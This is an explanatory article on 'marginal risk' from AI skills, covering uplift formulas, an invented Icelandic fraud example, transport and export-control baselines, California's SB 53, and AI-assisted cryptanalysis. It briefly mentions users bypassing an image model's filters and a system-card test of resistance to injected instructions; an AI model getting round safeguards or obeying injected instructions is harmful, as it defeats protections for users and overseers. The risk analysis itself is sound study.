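# Marginal risk: how much danger an AI skill adds to what attackers could already do

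## What marginal risk is and why it is asked about

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI model, or one of its skills, adds to the risk that would exist without it. It matters when deciding whether to release a model, how tightly to guard it and whether to regulate it. A model can help someone do harm yet add little risk if that person could have got the same help from a book, a hired expert, ordinary software or another model. Engineers have long compared risks this way for trams and railways. The term became common in AI during a dispute in 2023 and 2024 over models that anyone can download.

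Suppose a model can write fluent letters in Icelandic, a language with few speakers. Fraudsters abroad want to send Icelanders letters that seem to come from a bank or a lottery. Before the model existed, they could pay a translator or use translation software, and the result was sometimes good enough.

Writing such letters is a skill, something the model can do. A threat actor is a person or group who would use the skill to do harm, here a would-be fraudster. The baseline is the world used for comparison, in which the actor lacks the skill but still has other tools, people and models, here translators and translation software. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk, from all sources, in the world with the skill. Marginal risk is that total minus the risk in the baseline world.

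Suppose that out of 1,000 would-be fraudsters, 2% would successfully commit a fraud in a given year with the baseline tools, and 3% would with the model. That makes 20 frauds without the model and 30 with it. The model is cheaper than a translator, so every fraudster has switched to it, and the police find an AI-written letter in all 30 cases. The absolute risk is 30 frauds a year, but the marginal risk is only 10, because 20 would have happened without the model.

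Nobody could identify the ten frauds that AI added. The police can count the 30 letters, but someone has to estimate the 20 frauds that would have happened without AI. So even with a careful count of incidents "involving AI", AI could have added 30 frauds, 10 or none.

A bank deciding how many people to put on fraud cases needs the figure of 30, while a developer deciding whether to withhold the model needs the figure of 10, because withholding it would prevent only those cases. Withholding it would also take the model away from people with legitimate uses for it, such as writing to an Icelandic landlord. The same change can be described as a rise of one percentage point or a rise of one half, so a writer can make it look small or large by choosing between them.

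### The general formula

For each type of actor, multiply the number of actors by the change in the chance that one of them attempts the harm and succeeds, and by the harm that each success does. Then add up the types:

marginal risk = Σ (number of actors × change in the chance of attempt and success × harm per success)

We sum over types because an average can mislead. Suppose only half of the 1,000 fraudsters already write good Icelandic.

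| Type of actor | Number | Frauds without the model | Frauds with the model | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes good Icelandic | 500 | 15 (3%) | 15 (3%) | 0 |
| Does not | 500 | 5 (1%) | 15 (3%) | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 30 (3%) | 10 |

The totals are the same as before, but all the added fraud comes from people who could not write Icelandic. An experimenter who recruited only these people would find that the model tripled their success, but would find no uplift among good writers of the language.

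The chance of "attempt and success" also has two parts, the chance that someone tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds, and each can change without the other. Suppose that among the 500 people who do not write Icelandic, one in ten used to try and one in ten of those succeeded, giving 50 attempts and 5 frauds. With the model, one in five try and 15% of those succeed, giving 100 attempts and 15 frauds. An experiment that assigns people the task and counts how many complete it would measure only the rise from 10% to 15%. It would miss the extra 50 attempts, which come from people who used to be put off by the cost or effort.

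Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their estimates from nearly the same parts: the number of threat actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage from each successful attack. They first estimate these for actors who make little or no use of AI. Then they ask experts how each estimate would change given a piece of evidence about a model, such as its benchmark score. The companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), calls a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift", more attacks "volume uplift", and the ability to go after larger, richer or better defended victims "target uplift".

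The simple formula treats the harm per success as fixed, but target uplift can change it. If the average Icelandic victim loses 1,000 euros with or without the model, the model adds 10,000 euros of loss. If better letters also reach wealthier people and the average loss rises to 1,200 euros, total losses go from 20,000 to 36,000 euros, so the model adds 16,000. When several factors change together, an analyst has to calculate the whole product with and without the model, then subtract.

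Most of the inputs to such models are guesses. Murray and colleagues rely on structured expert judgement because there is little data on harm that people have done with AI, so their results can be no better than the experts' judgement. They give ranges instead of single figures. The exercise can still help two people who disagree about the total find out whether they differ over the number of attackers, the success rate or the damage.

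Marginal risk can also be negative. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) define it as the risk of a new system minus the risk of the one it replaces, so a negative value means an improvement. Their example is an organisation that wants to replace a human reviewer of grant applications with an AI system. Nobody knows how often the human reviewers were right, and finding out might take years or cost too much, but the organisation can have both review the same applications and compare the results. They therefore argue for measuring the difference in risk instead of its absolute level, which seems reasonable for grant applications.

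It carries over to misuse only in part. Nobody can observe the same year of fraud both with and without the model. The fraudster's new tool also adds to the old ones instead of replacing them, so a fraudster who finds it useless can go back to the translator. To bring fraud below 20 cases, the Icelandic model would mostly have to help defenders, for example by helping banks recognise suspicious letters.

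### An older rule from transport

French law on public transport includes a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new metro or tram system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing system. *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compares GAMAB with other ways of deciding how much risk to accept. The British principle ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") sets a maximum tolerable level of risk, and operators must still consider further reductions below that level. A German rule, MEM, starts from the rate of death from technological causes among children aged 5 to 15, the lowest of any age group. It fixes this rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and lets a new transport system add at most 1 per 100,000. GAMAB doesn't need a figure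 like these because it uses an existing system as the standard.

Much of the official guidance is about choosing what to compare a new system with. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from the French state agency for ropeways and guided transport, uses a slightly different name ("at least equivalent") for the same idea. It requires a reference system of the same kind, so metros are compared with metros and trams with trams. The reference system must have at least two years of operation and a good safety record, so a system with an unsatisfactory record cannot be used to justify a new one. Designers must also account for improvements in technical standards since the reference system opened.

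"Globally" means that a strength in one part of the system can make up for a weakness in another, but STRMTG limits this. A designer may not offset a greater danger of derailment or fire, which can kill many people at once, with fewer accidents involving single pedestrians. The designer also may not count the lives saved when motorists switch to the new tram. Roads are so much more dangerous than rails that almost any tram would pass if those lives counted, and the agency expects that the safety of future systems would then decline.

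Sources disagree somewhat about how demanding the rule is. Haugen and Rausand read "at least" as requiring continuous improvement, while STRMTG reads it as forbidding any decline in safety, measured against standards that rise over time. A decree of 9 May 2003 made the rule a legal duty for urban guided transport, according to an earlier STRMTG guide, and STRMTG's *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)* now extends it to driverless road vehicles.

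The choice of baseline becomes contentious with driverless vehicles because there are two obvious candidates. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists both GAMAB, which compares a new system with existing or earlier systems, and "positive risk balance", which compares it with a human-driven vehicle. A driverless shuttle that is safer than a human driver but less safe than last year's shuttle would meet positive risk balance but fail GAMAB.

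The analogy with AI misuse is weak because transport regulators check that the reference system is itself safe. The baseline for the Icelandic letters is whatever fraudsters already have, which nobody has certified as acceptable. Finding that a model adds no danger to that baseline therefore doesn't show that the existing danger is acceptable.

### The dispute over open-weight models

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot take them back or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI worried about this as early as 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages from February to November because it feared mass-produced disinformation. It found no evidence of misuse during the staged release.

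Events in 2022 and 2023 were less reassuring. Stability AI published the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and users soon bypassed its filters to make pornography, some of it showing real people who had not consented. Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers in early 2023. The weights quickly leaked, and two US senators wrote to the company to complain. In October 2023 a presidential executive order directed the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights.

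By 2024, researchers had published a good deal about what criminals, propagandists or terrorists might do with open AI models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that much of this work did not compare the models with tools people already had. An open language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for instance, but so could the internet. The paper proposed asking how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search, and called this increase the marginal risk. Some of its 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models.

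Their framework has six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. One of the two threats they worked through was the making of sexual images of real people without consent:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. These are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of acquaintances and public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping software. Users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
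3. Describe the existing defences. The software runs on ordinary computers and had already spread widely, so restricting it promised little. Platforms could still remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinated removals between them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can adapt an open model to produce images of one particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted model, people with no expertise can use it. They can also get round its safeguards easily. There were several documented cases with real victims.
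5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against what is new. The models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can stop their spread. Action against the specially adapted models, and against distribution of the images, looked feasible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Models already released will stay in use, and offenders can move to small or encrypted platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that good defences were hard to find. Photoshop had been available for the same purpose for years, but this made little difference to their conclusion because using Photoshop takes skill and time, while the new models require hardly any of either.

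They reached the opposite conclusion about the automated search for flaws in software. Attackers had long had automatic tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools first, with better access to the systems. They knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. The comparison with closed models gave no clear reason for alarm either. The closed ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 both found the flaw in the same piece of code. A provider who sees such a request cannot easily tell whether the user means to repair the flaw or exploit it.

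That second verdict dates from February 2024 and was made on the condition that defenders kept better access to the best tools, invested in using them, and did not lose ground as models improved. Anyone applying it to later models has to check those assumptions again.

Kapoor and colleagues then held seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, against the six steps. They found six of them incomplete. Four gave no evidence of added risk at all:

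- Hazell's 2023 study of personalised phishing described how unskilled fraudsters could leave the writing to a language model. It did not examine whether the emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems.
- Seger and colleagues, writing in 2023 about malware among other dangers, did not compare open models with what an attacker could find online or get out of a closed model.
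- Gopal and colleagues, also in 2023, studied whether open models could help untrained people towards a pandemic pathogen, and made no comparison with information already on the internet.
- Musser in 2023 showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought likely to be the larger expense.

The omission in Musser's study is easy to repeat. Someone who measured only the price of a letter in Icelandic would miss that the attacker also needs a bank account to receive the victim's payment, which the model does not help provide.

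Two more studies assessed marginal risk only in part. Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper, which covered voice-cloning scams, discussed the effects of openness but hardly compared it with the alternatives. Lakatos (2023) linked the growth of services for fake intimate images to open models but did not consider what closed models or Photoshop would have made possible. The only complete study was Thiel and colleagues' 2023 paper on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. As a baseline, it reported that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined. It also described the existing defences and presented evidence that most of the generated images came from the Stable Diffusion family of open models.

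The "six of seven" figure is easy to overinterpret, because Kapoor and colleagues picked only one study for each type of misuse and did not require that it had set out to make a comparison. They said explicitly that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. They found that these studies, taken alone, had not shown an added risk, though there may have been one. Whether regulators should wait for such proof is a separate question. They also acknowledged that their framework leaves out the benefits of release and any danger that nobody has yet thought of.

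The term has remained in use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes marginal risk as a central concept in many analyses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, weighs openness against its marginal risks at each of six stages of risk management, from identifying risks to governing them. Companies also apply the idea to closed models. One company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its risk threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", though the reviewers criticise the company for not defining how much uplift is material.

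### What a claim of marginal risk has to specify

A bare statement that a model "adds little risk" cannot be checked, because it omits the terms of the comparison.

One of these is the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several used for AI: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Different baselines give different figures, all of which could be correct. In the Icelandic example, the model adds 10 frauds compared with translation software, none compared with a world in which a rival sells an equally fluent model, and perhaps 25 compared with a world that had no translators or translation software.

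Anyone making a claim about marginal risk also has to specify whose abilities they mean. All ten added frauds were committed by people who could not write Icelandic, so an assessor who considered only professional criminals would have reported zero. The added risk also depends on who can use the model. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise to run and adapt that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. These actors often have the best alternatives too. The added risk should be greatest among people who can use the model and had no good substitute for it, a group that may be large or small.

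The figure of ten frauds a year also applies only to one particular year. It may change as translation software improves, banks change their procedures, and Icelanders learn to distrust well-written letters about lotteries. Some assessors keep the comparison world fixed at a past year and others update it as the market changes, so they can reach very different conclusions about the same model.

Finally, a claim may concern one model or all of them together. Suppose two companies each offer an equally fluent Icelandic model. If only one company withdraws its model, the fraudsters use the other, so each model by itself adds nothing, but withdrawing both would prevent ten frauds. Or suppose ten models appear one after another, each raising the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point over the one before. Every developer can truthfully report that its model adds only one fraud a year, which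 hardly seems enough to delay a release, yet together the ten models raise the rate from 2% to 3%. Williams and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation, in which each step is too small for anyone to object to.

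## When is something already available?

Kapoor and colleagues criticised earlier studies for ignoring what people could already find on the internet. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake, and assume that every attacker already has whatever is on the internet. The usual argument is "it is on the internet, so the model adds nothing". Sometimes this is correct, but it depends on four premises:

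1. The information exists outside the model.
2. The person who wants it can find it and recognise that it is right.
3. It is enough for the task.
4. Getting it without the model costs no more in money, time or exposure.

Help that exists somewhere is available to a particular person in practice only if they could find it, afford it, trust it and use it in time.

In the Icelandic example, grammars, dictionaries and newspapers have been in public libraries for generations. Any of the 500 fraudsters who could not write Icelandic could in principle have learned it from them, but that would have taken years, and none of them did. So the model tripled the number of frauds they committed without giving them anything that was not already public.

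### Testing the premises

Sometimes information exists but only a small group has it. Kryptos, a sculpture at CIA headquarters, carries four encrypted messages. According to Scientific American, a CIA analyst, David Stein, solved three of them by hand in 1998, but the agency revealed this only after a computer scientist, Jim Gillogly, announced his own solutions in 1999. Gillogly therefore could not have looked up Stein's solutions.

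Information on a public website is easier to get, but a reader still has to find it and judge whether it is right, which is hard for a novice. In a report to Congress on bomb-making information, the US Department of Justice (1997) cited an internet user who complained that a recipe from an online discussion group had nearly cost him his arms. It also described two children, aged 11 and 14, who were badly burned in 1996 while following instructions from the internet. A model can be wrong too, so the question is how much more often a novice succeeds with the model than with a search engine. Researchers have tested this in trials that give some participants a model and others only internet search.

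The public information also has to be enough for the task. Public sources may leave out steps or knowledge that practitioners gain only by doing, and a model that fills those gaps adds risk. If the actor instead lacks money, equipment or materials, the model adds little risk because of that shortage, not because the information was already online. The model could add more risk if the actor later gets the materials.

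The last premise covers everything a person gives up to get the help, including secrecy. A hired expert can often guess what a client is planning, and may refuse or go to the police. American law gives experts a strong reason to do so. Anyone who teaches another person to make a bomb, knowing that the person intends to use it in a federal crime of violence, faces up to 20 years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). People can use a search engine without explaining their motives, although the police may later obtain a record of their searches.

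The sources of help therefore differ in several ways at once. Here are three ways to get a fraudulent letter in Icelandic, with invented prices and times:

| | Grammar and dictionary | Hired translator | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Poor, unless the user learns the language | Good | Good |
| Completeness | The user has to build every sentence | Finished letter | Finished letter |
| Cost | Almost nothing | 100 euros | A few cents |
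| Speed | Months or years | Two days | Seconds |
| Ease of finding | Easy | Hard, if the translator must be willing to help a fraudster | Easy |
| Follow-up questions | None | Yes, for a further fee | Yes |
| Risk of being noticed | Very low | The translator may call the police | The provider may block or report the request, but nobody sees requests to an open-weight model at home |

A fair comparison considers each alternative as a whole. The translator matches the model on quality but not on price or secrecy, while the grammar is cheap and private but far too slow. No fraudster had a single source of help that was good, cheap and private, but an assessor could easily conclude otherwise by combining the translator's quality with the grammar's price and privacy.

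### What people have done with public sources

Public information is enough for some actors. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, began a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country could design a credible nuclear weapon without secret information. It gave the task to three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and could use only open literature. The project took about three years instead of the planned one. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US records, reports that the physicists succeeded. A senior weapons designer later told them that their device would have produced an explosion of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

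This is evidence against the idea that building a bomb depends on a secret that would fit in a few pages. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. A model that could explain the open literature would have saved such a government some time, but it probably would not have determined whether the government got a design.

The result applies to fewer actors than it may seem to. The three physicists were in the top quartile of Americans with doctorates in physics, and the laboratory's James Frank suggested at a briefing that not just any three physicists could have done it. They had the laboratory's computers for their calculations, and they only had to produce a design. The project estimated that a plant to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year, and would need several hundred staff.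 Access to that material remains the main barrier to nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive.

The managers also allowed the physicists to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's surprised look might have told them whether they were on the right track. If feedback that slight counts as help, then an assistant that answers follow-up questions and points out mistakes gives its user much more than the open literature does.

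The declassified reports still omit the bibliography that the physicists used. US Department of Energy reviewers withheld it and all discussion of it, although every publication listed was unclassified. Having the list would save someone much of the work of deciding what to read. A useful selection of sources can therefore be unavailable even when every source in it is public.

The Justice Department's report concerned much simpler weapons and much less qualified people. Congress asked for it after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely devoted to making bombs and other weapons, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. The department concluded that anyone interested could easily obtain detailed instructions.

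It also looked at whether criminals used bomb-making instructions. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered literature that the suspects had taken from the internet. The FBI counted almost four times as many bombing incidents in 1994 as in 1984, but the department said it had no data on how much of the increase, if any, came from the wider availability of instructions.

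Both sides of the argument can cite these findings. Instructions were easy to find, so one more copy may have made little difference. But some bombers went to the internet for them even though libraries already had books with instructions. Nobody knows how many of the 30 would have used a book instead, or given up, just as nobody could say which of the Icelandic frauds happened only because of AI.

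Even though the information was easy to find, the department supported a new criminal law against some kinds of further help, which Congress passed after attempts in three successive Congresses. The law applies to people who spread instructions intending them to be used for a violent crime, or who teach someone they know to be planning one. It does not cover ordinary reference books. Legislators evidently thought that personal instruction could be dangerous even when the same facts were in a library. A chatbot falls somewhere between a reference book and a teacher who knows the student's plans, since it gives personal instruction but its developer usually knows very little about the people using it.

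### The foreign-availability test

Export law has had to define availability more exactly. If a foreign company already sells an equivalent machine, an American export ban may only cost American firms their sales. US rules therefore let exporters argue that a controlled item has "foreign availability". The official text, in eCFR's *Title 15*, sets four criteria:

- The item is "available-in-fact" to a country that produces it or can obtain it from a third country.
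- The source is outside the jurisdiction of the United States.
- There is a "sufficient quantity" to make the American control ineffective. For the countries at which the controls are aimed, this means enough to meet their military needs, so that American exports would not contribute significantly to their military potential.
- The item is of "comparable quality". It has the characteristics named in the control list and is alike in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

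An exporter can use the test to challenge the denial of a licence or to ask the government to drop the licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency in the US Department of Commerce, gathers evidence and consults the departments of defence and state before the Secretary of Commerce decides. An exporter who successfully challenges a denial gets approval only for the items, countries and quantities in the claim.

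Exporters have to support the claim with evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts, for example, an advertisement showing that the item is for sale in the foreign country. The eCFR also lists manufacturers' catalogues, articles in reputable trade publications, photographs and eyewitness depositions. An AI developer that says help was "already available" could provide similar evidence by naming the source and timing how long people like the feared attackers take to find and use it.

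Under the rules, an item available only under a licence from a country that cooperates with American controls ordinarily does not count as available to countries outside the controlled group. By the same reasoning, a dangerous skill in a rival's model would not count as available if the rival's safeguards reliably kept attackers from using it.

Even when a claim succeeds, the president can keep the control in place after finding that removing it would harm national security. The president must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the foreign availability, so the law treats availability partly as something governments can change. The test covers only controls imposed for national security, and encryption products that moved from the military control list to the commercial one in 1996 are exempt from its mandatory reviews.

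The test was designed for goods bought by governments, which makes it easier to apply than a test for AI skills would be. A government can inspect a machine tool before paying for it, but a novice cannot inspect a set of instructions in the same way. The quantity criterion also works differently for skills, because any number of people can read a web page while an expert's time is limited.

### California's exclusion for public information

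California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies a test of availability to AI. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk" from their most powerful models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

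The definition excludes risks from information a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the exclusion was one of several amendments meant to address opponents' concerns.

The word "information" limits the exclusion to information the model outputs. If a model itself breaks into a computer network, the developer cannot claim the exclusion by pointing to a public textbook on the technique. A working program that the model writes for a user is a less clear case, because it is both information and a tool.

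"Publicly accessible" excludes secret documents and presumably the private knowledge of experts, but it includes information that is hard to find. For example, a thesis in a single university library may be open to any visitor and still be unknown to nearly everyone who would misuse it.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was stricter. The version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) excluded only information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". In a discussion of *my takes on sb 1047*, one reader pointed out that a developer could therefore be liable for harm from public information if no ordinary person could have accessed it. That wording is closer to a test of whether people can actually get the information, though an "ordinary person" is a strange standard for weapons, because the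 people who try to make them may have more training and patience than most.

"In a substantially similar form" is the hardest phrase to interpret, and the statute does not define it. Suppose a model collects twelve facts from twelve scientific papers, discards those that later work has contradicted and arranges the rest in order. Every fact is public, but nobody has published the ordered list. The exclusion should be judged against the list as a whole. A developer could argue that it applies to each fact separately, but then "form" would mean nothing, since arranging scattered facts mainly changes their form. The Department of Energy's treatment of the Nth Country bibliography supports judging the whole list, because its reviewers withheld a selection of entirely public works.

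Follow-up answers raise a similar problem when a user describes a failed attempt and the model works out what went wrong. A textbook may state the general principle, but no public source discusses that particular failure, so it seems hard to call the textbook "substantially similar" to the model's answer. Much of what makes assistance "expert-level" is this kind of selecting, correcting and explaining, so the exclusion may cover little of the help that the law is concerned with.

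The phrase "other than a foundation model" prevents a developer from citing a competitor's foundation model to show that help was already available. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so the definition includes small and open-weight models. SB 1047 ruled out only "covered" models, which were very large and expensive to train, and their derivatives, so a developer could have cited help from a smaller model as already available. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an otherwise close summary, paraphrases the exclusion as covering information accessible without a "frontier model", which would again let a developer cite smaller models.

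Some web pages will still be difficult to classify. If a person posts a model's answer on a public website, the source might be either the website or the model. If websites count, the exclusion will cover more information as people publish more model answers.

New York has adopted the same test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it closely follows the California law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the exclusion almost word for word. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

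### Skills that experts had but did not use

Sometimes no public source contains the answer, but experts could have worked it out. Two episodes from 2026 suggest that this is a weaker reason than it seems for saying that the model adds nothing.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is authentic, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for a US government standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack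 effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest key size, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems.

The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack if somebody could find it efficiently. They had left open whether anyone could, and the model found such a symmetry. So specialists knew of a promising place to look, and some might well have succeeded with enough time.

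Old ciphers are a simpler case, because anyone could try them. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a historian of codes, keeps a public list of unsolved historical ciphers, and he was still adding to it in October 2025, when he posted a French letter from 1657 on the blog Cryptiana. The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) reports that a year later codebreakers were calling AI a "turning point", and that some had mixed feelings about how easily it solved puzzles that had long defeated people. The engineer Carter Church, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. He gave the model a single blurry scan from a 1969 journal, and it both transcribed the marks and broke the code. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) points out that different specialists normally do these two jobs.

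It is unclear whether these models supplied ability or only effort. The quotation in the headline of TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'* suggests it was effort, and some of Anthropic's account fits that. Two copies of the model looked into the key idea for the HAWK attack, and one dismissed it too early while the other carried on and made it work. In a second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, the model at first declined to try because so many people had already studied the problem, a choice a human expert might well have made too.

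But persistence was not always enough. A tester writing for Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, spent months trying to get various leading models to solve an important unsolved cipher, but never got a verified solution. Claude Fable 5.1 then solved an unsolved cipher after a simple request and some encouragement. The tester had already been persistent with the earlier models, so the newer model must have added some ability too.

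Even if experts have the necessary ability, they have little time. Suppose 30 people can break a certain type of cipher, each can spare 100 hours a year, and each cipher takes 300 hours. Together they can break ten a year. A list of 200 would take them 20 years, and they would start with the most interesting ones. A model that needs six hours per cipher could finish the list in 50 days of continuous running. In export law's terms, the experts' skill is of comparable quality but not available in sufficient quantity.

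The same shortage has protected many computer systems. An obscure system can stay safe for years only because no capable person has bothered to attack it. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may contain weaknesses that models will soon be able to find. When attacks take less effort, systems lose that protection, though defenders can use the same models to look for the flaws first.

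Checking some of the results also still takes experts. The model took a week to find its attack on the weakened AES, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it worked. An attacker who can test a result this way does not need an expert to confirm it.

The argument that experts could have done it anyway is therefore stronger when the attacker employs such experts. An intelligence agency has codebreakers and can assign them to any target. A model may save it time, but its analysts might have found the weakness anyway, and might already have done so in secret, as happened with Kryptos. A small criminal group has no codebreakers and would struggle to hire one for an illegal job. For that group, it makes almost no difference that a few dozen specialists could in principle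 have found the same weakness.

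## Which world to compare with

Whether a criminal group could have got the same help elsewhere depends on which alternatives the assessor counts. Other companies' AI models are clearly among the group's options today. But an assessor measuring how much AI has changed crime since 2021 cannot include those models in the baseline, because they are part of the change being measured.

### Five baselines for one skill

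Williams and colleagues list four candidate baselines, and a world with no AI at all is a fifth. The table applies each one to the Icelandic letters. As before, 1,000 fraudsters commit 30 frauds a year when they have the model. The other figures are invented.

| Comparison world | Frauds a year in that world | Added by the model | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all, only human translators and dictionaries | 12 | 18 | How much has AI as a whole changed fraud? |
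| The tools of 2021, including that year's translation software | 20 | 10 | How much have newer tools changed it since 2021? |
| The developer's previous model | 27 | 3 | What does the upgrade change? |
| The best model now available, a rival's equally fluent one | 30 | 0 | What would withholding this model achieve? |
| A professional Icelandic writer for every fraudster | 34 | −4 | Is the model as good as an expert? |

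The model is the same in every row. Its developer could truthfully report that it raises fraud by 150%, by 50%, by 11% or not at all, or that it does worse than a person.

The first row depends on what counts as AI. Translation software has used neural networks for years, so the table counts it as AI and excludes it from the world without AI, which makes the figure there 12 instead of 20. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* allows some insignificant use of AI in its baseline, which it compares with a world in which every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. This is the widest gap available, so it will overstate AI's present effect if some criminals have been slow to adopt the new tools.

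Murray and colleagues point out that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no ordinary baseline. Without AI the risk would be zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk.

A fixed past year can mean two things. The assessor can estimate how many frauds today's fraudsters would commit with only the tools of 2021, or look up how many frauds the police recorded that year. Suppose the police recorded 14, because fewer people were attempting fraud then. Compared with that record, the model seems to add 16 frauds a year, but six of those are due to there being more fraudsters now. The first method isolates the effect of the tools, but it gives only an estimate.

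Companies often compare a new model with the previous one in the documents they publish with a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra throughout with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from Sol's 96.23%. A customer deciding whether to upgrade needs this kind of figure. But Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest level of danger for cyberattacks. A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous because it is more capable.

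Using the fourth baseline requires deciding whose models to include. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes a company's own models or only those of its competitors. It is also unclear whether to include models that competitors are expected to release soon. If every company counted those, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

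Comparing the model with a human expert is different, because hardly any fraudster has a professional Icelandic writer at hand. The figure of −4 measures how good the model is, and an assessor who took it for marginal risk would conclude that the model makes Iceland safer. To estimate risk from it, the assessor would need to know how many fraudsters could get such a writer.

### What the companies' frameworks use

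Since 2023, several AI developers have published frameworks for assessing and controlling the most serious dangers from their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these frameworks differ in how they define risk levels and the thresholds between them. One difference is the comparison world, which is often specified in a few words in the middle of a definition or in a footnote.

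OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it by giving novices (anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so novices in the baseline have search engines but no modern chatbot. Assuming unlimited access makes the threshold slightly harder to reach, because most people had less access to the 2021 tools.

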